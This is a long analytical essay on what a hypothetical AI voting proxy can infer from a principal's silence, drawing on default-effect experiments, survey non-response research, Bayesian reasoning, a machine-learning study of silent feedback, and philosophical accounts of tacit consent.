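Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, in which a person decides by asking herself a series of questions, such as why she should keep the bulbs and why she should swap them. Answering the first question makes it harder to remember answers to the next. A default leads her to start with the reasons for keeping the default, so she finds more reasons to keep it than to switch. This could be the mental process behind loss aversion, which describes the choices people make but not how they make them.

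If the theory is right, changing the order of the questions should change the choice. In a third experiment, 126 participants had to begin with either the case for the default or the case for the alternative. The default shifted choices by 39 points among those who began with the case for it. Among those who began with the case for the alternative, the difference was 7 points, which could easily be chance. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect, but the contrast is large.

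The order of a proxy's questions could therefore affect what it learns. Ana may favour the parking rule if the proxy asks what she would miss about it and then what she would gain from repeal, but she might favour repeal if it reverses the order. The proxy's designers could vary the order between principals and check whether the answers differ.

But the experiments don't show why reasons for the default come first. Someone who assumes that the contractor knows his trade may begin by thinking of what is good about his bulbs. Her thoughts would then come in the order that query theory predicts, even though she had taken the default as advice. She might not say so if asked about her motives, since people aren't always aware of what influenced them.

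The evidence on effort is also limited. In the second experiment, people who decided quickly kept the default 57 percent of the time and those who decided slowly 62 percent, a difference that could be chance. People who said they had chosen the easier option were more likely to have kept the default, although this link disappeared once Dinner and colleagues accounted for the other causes. But everyone had to answer the contractor, and swapping the bulbs involved no paperwork, so keeping the default can't have saved anyone much effort.

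### Saving by default in Afghanistan

The Afghan savings experiment, which Blumenstock and colleagues published in 2018, tested several causes of default effects in decisions about people's own pay. Roshan, the country's largest mobile phone operator, gave 949 of its employees a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery assigned half of them a default contribution of 5 percent of pay and the other half a default of zero. The lottery also determined whether Roshan would add nothing, 25 percent or 50 percent to what each employee saved over six months.

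After two months, 28 percent of the employees with a zero default were saving, compared with 68 percent of those with a 5 percent default. The 5 percent default raised participation about as much as offering to match half of people's contributions.

The lottery made implied endorsement an unlikely explanation, since staff knew that their employer hadn't chosen their default. In a survey of 428 employees about why they had or hadn't changed their contribution, nobody mentioned the employer. Some may still have suspected a motive. By the end of the study, 75 percent said they believed the matching payments had been random, while the rest disagreed or weren't sure. But suspicion among a minority seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 40 points.

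Paperwork can't explain much of the default effect either, because employees could change their contribution by phone, text, email or a visit to human resources. By the end of February, almost everyone who was going to switch unprompted had done so. Blumenstock and colleagues then tried three ways of getting the remaining employees to reconsider.

| What employees received | Number of employees | Switched that day or the next |
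|---|---|---|
| A phone survey about their finances and the account | 441 | 0.7% |
| A text with their contribution and the number to call to change it | 224 | 2.7% |
| The offer of a financial consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

If people had simply forgotten about the account, the surveys and texts should have worked better. In the consultation, an adviser also offered to calculate how much they would have at the end under different contributions, and let them switch during the call. Of the 95 people who asked for these calculations, 47 changed their contribution, compared with 7 of the 200 who had the consultation without the calculations. Those who asked may already have been inclined to switch, so the calculations may have mattered less than this comparison suggests.

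Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that many employees stayed because working out how much to save was hard and present bias led them to put it off. One man said he had meant to change his contribution in each of the previous six months but had never found time to think through his budget. The most present-biased employees were more likely to stay with the default. But the measure of present bias accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in who stayed, so we can infer little from it about any one employee. About nine in ten people who were offered a consultation still didn't switch.

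Loss aversion could still explain the default effect if employees became attached to both their new level of saving and their new level of spending as soon as they learned their default, so that any change felt like a loss. Blumenstock and colleagues think procrastination is more likely, but say that their data can't rule this out. The data do count against a simpler version, in which employees only disliked losing take-home pay. Employees with a 5 percent default and no matching payment would then have stopped saving, but 36 percent of them kept contributing exactly 5 percent.

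The light bulb and savings account results therefore point to different causes, but they are compatible because the decisions were so different. Participants in the second experiment took an average of 43 seconds to choose a bulb, while choosing a contribution meant thinking about rent, relatives and the next six months.

### What people choose when they have to choose

One way to find out what silent people want is to make them answer. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large American financial company that did this by accident. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees had to call if they wanted to join.

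Enrolment shortly after hiring was 28 percentage points higher under the form than under the phone system. Carroll and colleagues compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998, so other changes could have affected the result. For example, the company introduced loans and more investment options along with the phone system. But those changes made the plan more attractive, so they should have raised enrolment in the later group and narrowed the gap.

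If the two groups wanted the same things on average, at least 28 of every 100 new employees would have joined when made to answer but stayed out when they had to call to join. Results from Johnson and Goldstein's no-default group suggest the same pattern in organ donation.

However, active choice can't show why those people stayed out. It removes the default, which they might have read as advice or been reluctant to give up, and it also stops them from saving effort by doing nothing. Any of these could explain a change in their behaviour. Active choice also can't identify the 28, because it gives an estimate for a group of silent people and doesn't show what any particular one of them would have said.

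The answers also depend on the default people had before they were asked. When the Afghan experiment ended, Roshan stopped all matching payments and made every employee say whether they wanted to go on saving. Of the 161 people who had started with a zero default and no matching payment, only one had opted in during the first two pay periods. When they had to decide, 34 percent of those still taking part chose to save. Among employees who had started with a 5 percent default and no matching payment, 50 percent did. Saving for six months seems to have changed what some of them wanted or thought they could afford.

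So an active choice isn't a neutral measure of an existing preference. A compulsory form may also suggest that the employer thinks saving is important, and some people will choose badly. Carroll and colleagues argue that requiring a choice works best when people procrastinate and want very different things, and that a default may serve them better when they know little about the subject.

Some people won't answer at all. According to the American company's human resources staff, about 5 percent of new employees never returned the form. The company treated them as having declined, although it hadn't told anyone it would. A proxy faces the same problem if Ana ignores its question about parking, because it still has to decide what to do with her vote.

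### Does the effect last?

Much of the difference in outcomes between defaults comes from people who haven't acted yet. Carroll and colleagues estimate that employees under the phone system took up to 30 months to reach the average savings rate that employees chose at once when they had to fill in the form. Choukhmane's pension records support the same conclusion.

More recent work suggests that automatic saving does less in the long run than early results suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after people enrolled in nine American retirement plans. Many left their jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Once the researchers allowed for this, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. Automatic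 increases in the contribution rate added only about 0.3 percent, partly because many employees opted out of them.

These results don't show that the original default effects were false, but someone who is silent in January may act in June, or undo the default's effect when she changes jobs. Behavior measured soon after a default begins is therefore a poor guide to what people will eventually do, and even weaker evidence of what they want.

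### Nobody has measured this for Ana's vote

Dinner and colleagues doubted that one cause could explain every default effect. They expected effort to matter most when it is hard to work out what one wants, and implied endorsement to matter most when a choice has great social significance. Their example is the Kansas Board of Education, which changed sex education from an opt-out class to an opt-in one. Parents could easily take the change as a sign of what the board thought of the classes. Reference points, they suggested, should matter most when people don't know the options well and neither effort nor social pressure interferes.

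The light-bulb experiments couldn't test these predictions, but the predictions fit what researchers have found elsewhere. Trust mattered in Altmann and colleagues' card game, inattention in the Texan electricity market, and the difficulty of the decision in Afghanistan. A rule for interpreting silence that worked in one of these settings would fail in another.

None of the studies discussed here measures how much each cause contributes when people vote on public policy. Jachimowicz and colleagues sorted their studies into environmental, consumer and health decisions, with no category for votes. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel came closest by asking people about policies, but they didn't study why someone might never have mentioned one.

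A company with thousands of proxy users in Ana's city could run the missing experiment. Before the vote, it could ask users about the parking rule after randomly assigning them to four groups. The first group would be told who wrote the rule and why, the second would get a short explanation of what repeal would change, the third would be asked to start with the reasons for repeal, and the fourth would get only the question. If the explanation made the biggest difference to how many people answered and what they said, then many had probably been silent because they found the issue hard to think about. That result would only cover parking in one city, so the company would need to ask again before a vote on schools.

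## How far silence should change an estimate of someone's view

Until somebody runs that experiment, Ana's proxy can't determine why she has said nothing about parking. It can still work out how much her silence should change its estimate of her view, given a rough figure for how often people on each side speak up.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that, of 200 residents, 100 favour the parking rule and 100 oppose it. Supporters have less reason to speak about a rule already in force, so only 5 percent of them would have told their proxies their view, compared with 80 percent of opponents. That leaves 95 silent supporters and 20 silent opponents. A proxy whose principal is one of these 115 people should put the chance that she favours the rule at 95/115, or about 83 percent.

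Now suppose hardly anyone thinks about parking, so only 10 percent of opponents speak up, along with the same 5 percent of supporters. Then 95 supporters and 90 opponents are silent, and the chance that a silent resident favours the rule is 95/185, or about 51 percent.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone who favours existing policy stays silent, divided by the probability that someone who opposes it does. In the attentive city it is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and in the inattentive city 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A ratio of 1 means that silence gives no information about which side a person is on, and a ratio below 1 means that silence is evidence of opposition. The loss-averse residents who spoke up to defend the rule, for example, had a ratio of 0.5.

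The number of silent supporters is the number of supporters times the chance that each stays silent, and the same goes for opponents. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in its simplest form, where the odds are the chance of support divided by the chance of opposition:

odds after silence = odds before silence × likelihood ratio

Both examples started from even odds, but a proxy may have evidence for a different starting estimate. If Ana's views on taxes and schools suggested a 30 percent chance that she favours the rule, her silence would raise that to 67 percent in the attentive city and 31 percent in the inattentive one.

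Even if every supporter stays silent, the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the share of opponents who also stay silent. If one opponent in ten speaks up, silence can't raise a 50 percent estimate above 53 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, at least eight opponents in nine would have to speak up. So the proxy mainly needs to know how often opponents speak up.

### When the proxy doesn't know why people are silent

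Suppose the proxy thinks Ana's city is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive. Combining the two examples gives 400 residents. 300 of them are silent, and 190 of those favour the rule, so the proxy should estimate about a 63 percent chance that Ana favours it.

The answer is below 67 percent, the midpoint between 83 and 51, because silence is also evidence of inattention. Of the 300 silent residents, 185 live in the inattentive city, where silence is weak evidence of a person's view. Ana's silence therefore raises the chance that she lives there from 50 to about 62 percent.

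This matters even more when the silence is repeated. Suppose the city has consulted residents about the rule ten times and Ana has never replied. If the proxy applied the combined ratio of 1.73 once for each silence, it would be more than 99 percent sure that she favours the rule. But an opponent would be very unlikely to stay silent ten times in a row in the attentive city, and quite likely to do so in the inattentive one. If the cause of her silence is the same every time, and residents of each city decide afresh whether to reply at each consultation, the proxy should be about 77 percent sure. If the same few people reply every time, the other nine silences add no evidence and the proxy should remain 63 percent sure.

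### Silence from someone who defers

If Ana trusts the council to decide about parking, she has no reason to speak up, whether or not she would favour the rule if she judged it herself. Suppose that among residents who defer to the council, 98 percent of those who lean towards the rule stay silent, as do 96 percent of those who lean against it. The ratio of these two rates is 1.02, so silence is almost no evidence of which way a deferential resident leans.

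In the card game, the ratio is exactly 1 for a player who trusts the setter's information more than her own, because she keeps the default whichever colour her own information favours.

### Learning from people the default doesn't move

The proxy needs to know how many opponents stayed silent, but these people haven't told anyone that they are opponents. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a way to learn about such people when two similar groups face opposite defaults.

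Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper explains the method with an imaginary internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Under opt-in, 40 percent of customers give permission, and under opt-out 65 percent do. Customers who act against the default presumably do so because of what they prefer, so the 40 percent who opted in want to share their data and the 35 percent who opted out want privacy. If the customers under the two defaults are otherwise alike, 75 in every 100 would make the same choice under either default, and 40 of those 75, or 53 percent, prefer to share. The other 25 go along with the default.

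Besides requiring the groups to be similar, this calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the default doesn't change what people prefer. The second is that nobody chooses an option only when it isn't the default. The third is that people who make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose. This would be false of someone who undersaves under any default because she always puts the present first.

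Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea studied. In their data, 49.1 percent of employees were in the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9 percent were in it when the company enrolled them. So 63.2 percent would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7 percent of those employees wanted to be in the plan.

That leaves the 36.8 percent who followed the default, whose choices alone can't show what they wanted. To extend the result to them, a researcher has to assume something about how people who follow defaults differ from people who don't. The simplest assumption, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence, is that the two groups don't differ in what they want. Goldin and Reck's data was evidence against this assumption, because groups of employees who were less swayed by the default also tended to be keener on enrolment.

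The table shows how much depends on this assumption. The silent employees are the 50.9 percent who stayed out when they had to sign up, and the last column combines Goldin and Reck's figures to estimate what they wanted.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of silent employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same things as other employees | 77.7% | 56% |
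| They want the same things as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 51% |
| They follow it because they have less at stake | 56.1% | 41% |

Depending on the assumption, either most of the silent employees wanted to leave the default or most wanted to keep it.

The top row also shows why a proxy shouldn't look at the likelihood ratio alone. On that row's assumption, everyone who preferred to stay out was silent, and so were 37 percent of those who wanted to enrol, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. That makes silence fairly strong evidence of a wish to stay out, but most silent employees still wanted to enrol, because so many employees did to begin with.

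Deference is also a problem for this method, because employees who treat the default as advice may change what they prefer. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened, because employees whom the company hadn't automatically enrolled didn't move to the default contribution rate. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of Madrian and Shea's study, in which older employees did move towards the new default. Both could be true if the older employees copied the default investment fund but not the default rate.

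Goldin and Reck briefly discuss a referendum in which support depends on how the question is worded. Giving each wording to half the voters doesn't solve the problem, because voters swayed by the wording then split evenly and pull the result towards 50 percent. They suggest it may be best to isolate the voters whose answer would be the same under both wordings.

They also suggest varying how easily people are swayed by the default. Suppose the internet company simplifies its privacy settings for a random half of its customers. Of these customers, 45 percent opt in when the default is not to share data, and 50 percent opt out when the default is to share it, so 95 in 100 now choose consistently instead of 75. Only 5 of the additional 20 want to share their data, compared with 40 of the original 75. In this invented example, people who speak up only once it becomes easy are much less likely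 to want to share their data than those who spoke up before. A company that runs voting proxies could do the same by making it easier for some principals to state a view, although it would still learn nothing about those who stayed silent.

### People who have no opinion to report

Some people think it makes no sense to ask what the remaining customers or employees really want, because someone whose choice depends on the default may have no preference. Political scientists have argued about a similar question since 1964, when Philip Converse claimed that many Americans answered policy questions without having opinions on them.

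Converse used interviews in which the same people answered the same questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Converse could predict people's third answers as well from their first answers as from their second. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been a better guide.

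Converse concluded that a minority of people had firm views and that most of the others answered more or less at random. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for other questions. If it held for the typical question, about 30 percent of people would have had a firm view. All of them would have taken the same side twice, and so would half of the other 70 percent by chance, for a total of 65 percent.

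Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, but Converse found that people who had raised an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions. He thought the public consisted of many small publics, each following its own issues. If so, Ana's having talked to her proxy about schools is only weak evidence that she would have mentioned any objection to the parking rule.

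In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explained differently why answers change. They assumed that most people are torn on most political issues and answer based on whatever comes to mind first. Ana might resent the fines but also like finding a space after work. She would then oppose the rule on a day when she had just paid a fine and support it on a day when she had parked easily. She would have feelings about the rule without a settled view on whether to repeal it.

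In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller wrote that his 1992 book on public opinion had understated opinions that citizens "may not be able to articulate" in a survey. So a person who can't answer a question about parking limits may still care about something the limits affect.

A survey can easily hide the lack of an opinion if it doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer. In an experiment for *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half could answer "don't know", and the other half could only skip the question. The first group chose "don't know" or skipped 15 percent of the time, while the second skipped 0.05 percent of the time (10 times out of 19,240).

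Participants were most uncertain about the estate tax, with 38.5 percent answering "don't know". Without that option, a majority favoured abolishing the tax. One participant who had answered "don't know" and was then asked again without that option wrote to complain, "I have absolutely no idea if it should be kept in place or eliminated".

Elkjær and Wlezien expected that people without an opinion would guess, pushing the results towards an even split. Across all eight policies, the evidence for this was weak. It was stronger among people who knew little about politics, but only on some issues. On the estate tax, these people divided almost evenly when they had to choose a side. When they could say "don't know", only 39 percent of those who still took a side wanted to keep the tax. So if a proxy makes Ana choose between keeping and repealing the parking rule, she may give an answer she wouldn't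 have given if she could have said she had no view.

### Silent people who do have a view

Other people have an opinion but would rather not say it. *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) studied a 1992 survey that asked Americans whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and 35.3 percent gave none.

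Berinsky suspected that some people who didn't answer opposed government action but didn't want to seem racist. He used a statistical model with two linked parts, one predicting who would answer and the other what they would say. People who were more willing to answer than their circumstances would suggest also tended to be more supportive than expected. When Berinsky corrected for this, estimated support fell from 49.4 to 35.9 percent.

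Nobody could check that estimate against a real vote, so Berinsky tried the same method on the 1989 election for mayor of New York, in which David Dinkins, who was black, faced Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. A poll that ended the day before the election gave Dinkins 56.4 percent of the support for the two candidates, but he won only 51.2 percent of the votes cast for them. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3 percent for Dinkins without the correction and 51.8 percent with it. The corrected prediction is impressively close to the result, but one election can't show how well the method works in general.

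A rough calculation from the school figures suggests that only about one in nine of those who stayed silent supported government action, compared with about half of those who answered. On those numbers, silence was strong evidence of opposition, multiplying the odds that a person opposed government action by about 4.5.

Ana's proxy can't use that ratio, because the people in Berinsky's study were silent after an interviewer asked them a sensitive question, and few people would be embarrassed by their opinion on parking. Silent people can also lean the other way. Berinsky's later article *Silent Voices* (2002) found that the natural supporters of the American welfare state, such as poorer people, had more trouble forming coherent opinions about it. So silent people were more likely than others to oppose government action on schools, but probably more likely to support it on welfare. A rule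 that always counted them on the same side would be wrong about one of these issues.

### Adding "no view" to the calculation

The calculation at the start of this section divided everyone into supporters and opponents. Suppose instead that of every 100 residents, 20 favour the parking rule, 20 oppose it, and 60 have no view and say nothing. In the attentive city, where 5 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents speak up, the silent residents are 19 supporters, 4 opponents and the 60 with no view.

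Supporters still make up 83 percent of the silent people who have a view, but only 23 percent of all silent people, because 72 percent have no view. A proxy that reported an 83 percent chance that Ana favours the rule would leave out the most likely possibility, which is that she has no view.

In the inattentive city, 62 percent of people who stay silent have no view, and the rest are split almost evenly. So Ana's silence raises the probability that she has no view, whichever city she lives in.

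One could reply that the proxy only needs to predict what she would choose if asked. If people with no view pick a side at random, 59 percent of the silent residents in the attentive city would choose the rule. That is well below 83 percent, and more than half of those choosing it would have no view.

### A machine that learned what silence meant

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to let people train machines with rewards and punishments. Some earlier algorithms ignored any action that got no response, and others treated the lack of response as a reward of zero. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presented algorithms that inferred what a particular trainer's silence meant.

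They had people teach a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared at one of twelve points, the dog moved in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues described each trainer with two probabilities. One, μ+, is the chance that she does nothing after a move she thinks is right, and the other, μ−, is the chance that she does nothing after a move she thinks is wrong. They also allowed for a small chance, ε, that she misjudges the move. The probability of silence is then

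- (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− if the move was right
- εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− if the move was wrong

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives a likelihood ratio, as it did for Ana. The table shows the result for the three kinds of trainer that Loftin and colleagues simulated, with ε at 5 percent. The last column assumes the move was equally likely to be right or wrong before the trainer responded.

| Trainer | Silent after a right move | Silent after a wrong move | Chance the move was right, given silence |
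|---|---|---|---|
| Usually rewards and punishes | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mainly rewards | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mainly punishes | 86% | 14% | 86% |

The basic algorithm, SABL, took the trainer's type as given. For each position of the rat, it first gave all four moves the same probability of being the one the trainer wanted. It made the most probable move, observed the response, multiplied each move's probability by the chance of that response if the trainer wanted that move, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Then it repeated the process with the next rat.

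A more advanced version, I-SABL, also inferred what kind of trainer it had. Where rewards and punishments had already shown which move was right, it could check how often she had been silent after right and wrong moves, and use this to interpret her silence elsewhere. In practice, it averaged over all possible kinds of trainer, giving more weight to those that best explained her responses so far.

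Of the 227 trainers Loftin and colleagues classified, 125 mainly rewarded, 93 usually did both, 3 rarely did either, and only 6 mainly punished. A machine that treated silence as approval would have been right about those 6 but badly wrong about the 125. Many participants were amateur dog trainers, who were especially likely to rely on rewards, so other people might have behaved differently.

In a study with human trainers, SABL learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a number. SABL's assumptions in that study made silence uninformative, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. A smaller study with 43 participants is a better test of learning from silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions in that study, and SABL did so in 23 percent.

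In simulations, misreading silence harmed learning more than ignoring it did. With a trainer who mainly gave rewards, I-SABL took an average of 69 steps to identify the right behaviour in a grid of squares. SABL took 65 steps when it correctly treated silence as disapproval, and 153 when it ignored silence. When it treated silence as approval, it failed to learn the right behaviour in most runs.

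*Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) reviewed this approach, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) examined feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior. Such feedback makes silence harder to interpret, because a trainer who praised the dog's first correct moves may stop praising them once the dog gets them right every time. Her silence, which at first meant disapproval, would then mean approval.

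A proxy could apply I-SABL's central idea to issues on which it later learned the principal's view. Suppose it has asked Ana about 40 existing policies, and she opposed 20 and favoured 20. Before it asked, she had raised 3 of the policies she opposed and 2 of those she favoured. She had been silent about 90 percent of the policies she favoured and 85 percent of those she opposed, a ratio of 1.06.

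Forty answers are too few to measure the ratio precisely, and the proxy may have asked about issues more prominent than parking. It could estimate the ratio better by combining the records of many principals, but people differ in how readily they complain, as the dog trainers differed in how they taught. Ana had said nothing about 17 of the 20 policies she turned out to oppose, so the proxy should at least be cautious about treating her silence as approval.

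## When silence counts as acceptance

Even if Ana's proxy were 95 percent sure that she favours the parking rule, it wouldn't have her permission to vote for the rule. Similarly, a neighbour who is 95 percent sure that she would lend him her car still has to ask before taking it.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) defines consent as an act by which a person deliberately gives someone else a right to do what normally only she would be free to do. He distinguishes this from approval, an attitude sometimes also called consent. Ana could approve of the parking rule without authorising anyone to vote for it. She could also authorise a friend by telling him to vote however he liked on parking, even if she had no view herself. If Simmons is right, Ana can give a proxy her acceptance only through an act.

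Some behaviour suggests that a person would have consented if asked. Simmons says such behaviour may "imply consent", but he doesn't count it as consent. A high likelihood ratio could show at most that Ana's silence implies consent in this sense. For the proxy to have her permission, her silence would have to be an act of consent itself, which philosophers call tacit consent.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

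In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke tried to explain why laws bind people who have never promised to obey them. He argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land there, lodging for a week or merely travelling on the highway. On this view, Ana consented to the parking rule by living in the city.

Even if Locke was right about tacit consent, Ana's proxy couldn't infer from it that she wants to keep the two-hour parking limit. In his account, tacit consent obliges a person to obey the laws while she stays, and it ends when she gives up her property there and leaves. It doesn't make her a member of the society, which he thought required an express promise. A tourist who parks in Ana's city for the afternoon has to obey the limit, but nobody would treat that as a vote to keep it. Ana can also obey the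 limit while hoping that the city repeals it.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that we can infer consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance to the government they were born under, so he thought it would be absurd to say that they chose it. Many also couldn't leave, and Hume asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages is really free to go. He compares this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, when his only alternative is to jump into the ocean.

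Hume also imagined a usurper who banishes the king and rules so strictly for ten years that nobody dares to complain. When the king returns with a foreign army, the people welcome him with joy. If living quietly under a ruler amounted to consent, the people had consented to the usurper they hated, and their silence would support his claim as much as the king's.

Hume accepted that real consent is the best foundation a government can have, but thought it very rare. Simmons largely agrees, and argues that Locke confused consent with other reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness or gratitude for roads and police. Those reasons might explain why Ana should pay her parking fines, but they don't give anyone the right to use her vote.

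Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a version of tacit consent based on the absence of active dissent instead of residence. This avoids the problem of the peasant who can't leave. But a government that faces no protest may have a claim to rule even if some quiet citizens haven't authorised anyone to vote in their name. A proxy that relied on the absence of dissent would also still have to decide whether Ana's silence counts as acceptance, since all it knows is that she hasn't objected.

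### When saying nothing is an act

Simmons doesn't think tacit consent is a fiction. He imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", including any who dislike Tuesdays. Simmons gives five conditions for treating silence in this way:

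1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting wouldn't have extremely bad consequences for her.

The first three conditions rule out silence that results from a misunderstanding. The chairman would break the fourth if he accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring, and the fifth if he had the power to imprison objectors and always used it. Being nervous about speaking to him, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, wouldn't excuse a member's silence. Simmons also allows that the conditions needn't hold if the person confirms that she meant her silence as consent.

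Ana's silence doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has asked her to authorise anything. Suppose instead that her proxy messages her on Monday to say that it will vote on Friday to keep the parking rule unless she taps a button by Thursday evening. If she reads and understands the message and decides to let the vote go ahead, she has consented, whatever she thinks about parking. If the message lands in her spam folder, she hasn't consented, although her proxy would see no response in either case.

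### Testing the three explanations

Deference can meet Simmons's conditions. Ana might read the message, assume the proxy's designers chose a sensible default, and leave it in place. She would be knowingly letting the proxy vote. Simmons's examples of consent include letting a friend handle one's finances and agreeing to be governed by a majority, and neither requires an opinion on each decision that follows. So Ana's deference could be adequate permission even though it is poor evidence of what she thinks of the rule.

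But she has to know about the proxy's default. If she trusts the council to manage the city's parking but doesn't know what her proxy does with her vote when she is silent, her trust gives the proxy no authority.

Silence due to inattention doesn't meet the first condition. Kim, the Texan who didn't know she could switch electricity supplier, couldn't consent to a default she didn't know she had. If the proxy can't tell whether Ana read its message, it can't tell whether she, like Kim, is unaware of the default.

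The effort of opting out is different, because a person can know what her silence will do and still decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble. Rosa, who stayed because switching would have saved her only two dollars a month, could have consented if her supplier had told her that staying would count as agreement. She could have done so even though she preferred the competitor, just as a board member can consent to a Tuesday meeting he would rather avoid.

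Dev is a harder case. If his supplier had given him a clear deadline and he had let it pass while still meaning to switch, he would have met all five conditions. But Simmons also requires consent to be intentional, and Dev intended to leave. The supplier might reasonably hold him to the deadline so that it could plan, but that wouldn't mean he had agreed. A proxy has less justification for treating his silence as acceptance, since it can send him a reminder and abstain if he doesn't answer.

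Loss aversion gives Ana a motive for keeping the parking rule, but having that motive isn't the same as authorising the proxy to vote for it. She would probably authorise the vote if the proxy asked, assuming she would be miserable without her parking space. Similarly, someone who would be devastated to lose her house has an excellent reason to insure it, but an insurer can't bill her for a policy just because she would have wanted one.

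### Comparing mistakes about organ donors

The most detailed philosophical arguments about silence come from the debate over organ donation. Michael Gill, in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, argues that an opt-out system would be morally better than America's opt-in system. Douglas MacKay, in *Opt-out and consent*, sets out and criticises Gill's argument.

According to Gill, respecting a competent person's autonomy means leaving her body alone unless she gives explicit permission. That rule can't apply to someone who is brain-dead, because doctors have to do something with her body and she can no longer authorise anything. They should therefore treat it as she would have wished. Gill considers taking organs from someone who objected to donation and leaving the organs of someone who wanted to donate comparable mistakes, because both go against the person's wishes. He favours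 the system that leads to the fewest such mistakes, which he thinks is opt-out, since most people want to donate.

Gill's argument that opt-out makes fewer mistakes relies on objectors paying attention and opting out. Williams and Manson (2022), in *'Take my kidneys but not my corneas'*, report that before England adopted an opt-out system in 2020, 65 percent of people said they were willing to donate and 39 percent had registered. If everyone on the register was willing, opt-in misclassified 26 people in every 100. If nobody had opted out under the new system, it would have misclassified up to 35. Opt-out therefore makes fewer mistakes only if at least ten of those 35 opt out or don't really object.

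One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, raise the possibility that people mind being wrongly listed as donors more than being wrongly listed as non-donors. If 18 of the 35 opt out, 17 people are still wrongly listed as donors. Opt-out then makes fewer mistakes, 17 against 26, but if each of its mistakes is twice as bad, it does worse, by 34 to 26.

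Some people object to having to act to protect a decision they consider theirs. One woman interviewed for *'It's like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men'*, a study of people who planned to opt out, asked, "why should I have to go and take my name off a register?" Her objection would apply even if the register listed everyone correctly.

MacKay's main objection is that Gill starts with doctors deciding what to do with a brain-dead patient, when it is too late to ask her. A donor register deals with people who can still answer. MacKay compares this to a surgeon who knows that his patient might need a blood transfusion while she is unconscious. Some people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and he doesn't know whether she is one. Even if he thinks she would probably accept blood, he should ask her before the operation.

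MacKay thinks we should ask when asking isn't unreasonably burdensome, when the decision may actually arise, and when the choice is likely to matter to the person. Ana's proxy can ask with one message, and the date of the vote is set. The proxy doesn't know whether parking matters to her, so the third condition might excuse it from asking about every minor item on a long ballot. But that wouldn't authorise it to vote on the items it didn't ask about.

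There is another reason Gill's argument doesn't apply to Ana. He drops the requirement of explicit permission because doctors have to do something with a body. A proxy can usually abstain, although in some places, such as Minnesota, abstaining on a constitutional amendment counts as voting no.

Williams and Manson add that general support can hide strong objections to particular kinds of donation. In Britain, 10 percent of registered donors aren't willing to give their corneas. They imagine a country where 85 percent of people would donate organs or tissue but only 35 percent would donate corneas, and point out that officials couldn't honestly use the 85 percent figure to justify presuming consent to cornea donation. Similarly, a poll showing that most residents like most of the city's policies wouldn't justify presuming that Ana supports the parking rule.

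### Does staying on the register amount to consent?

As MacKay and Williams and Manson describe his view, the philosopher Ben Saunders defends opt-out on the grounds that people who don't opt out have actually consented, like board members who stay silent when the chairman asks for objections. His defense therefore doesn't depend on guessing what they want. A legitimate state can decide that silence counts as consent, so long as it communicates this clearly and doesn't make opting out unreasonably burdensome. Govert den Hartogh's *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011) sets stricter conditions. The person should be fully informed about what her silence means, and the burden of objecting should be insignificant.

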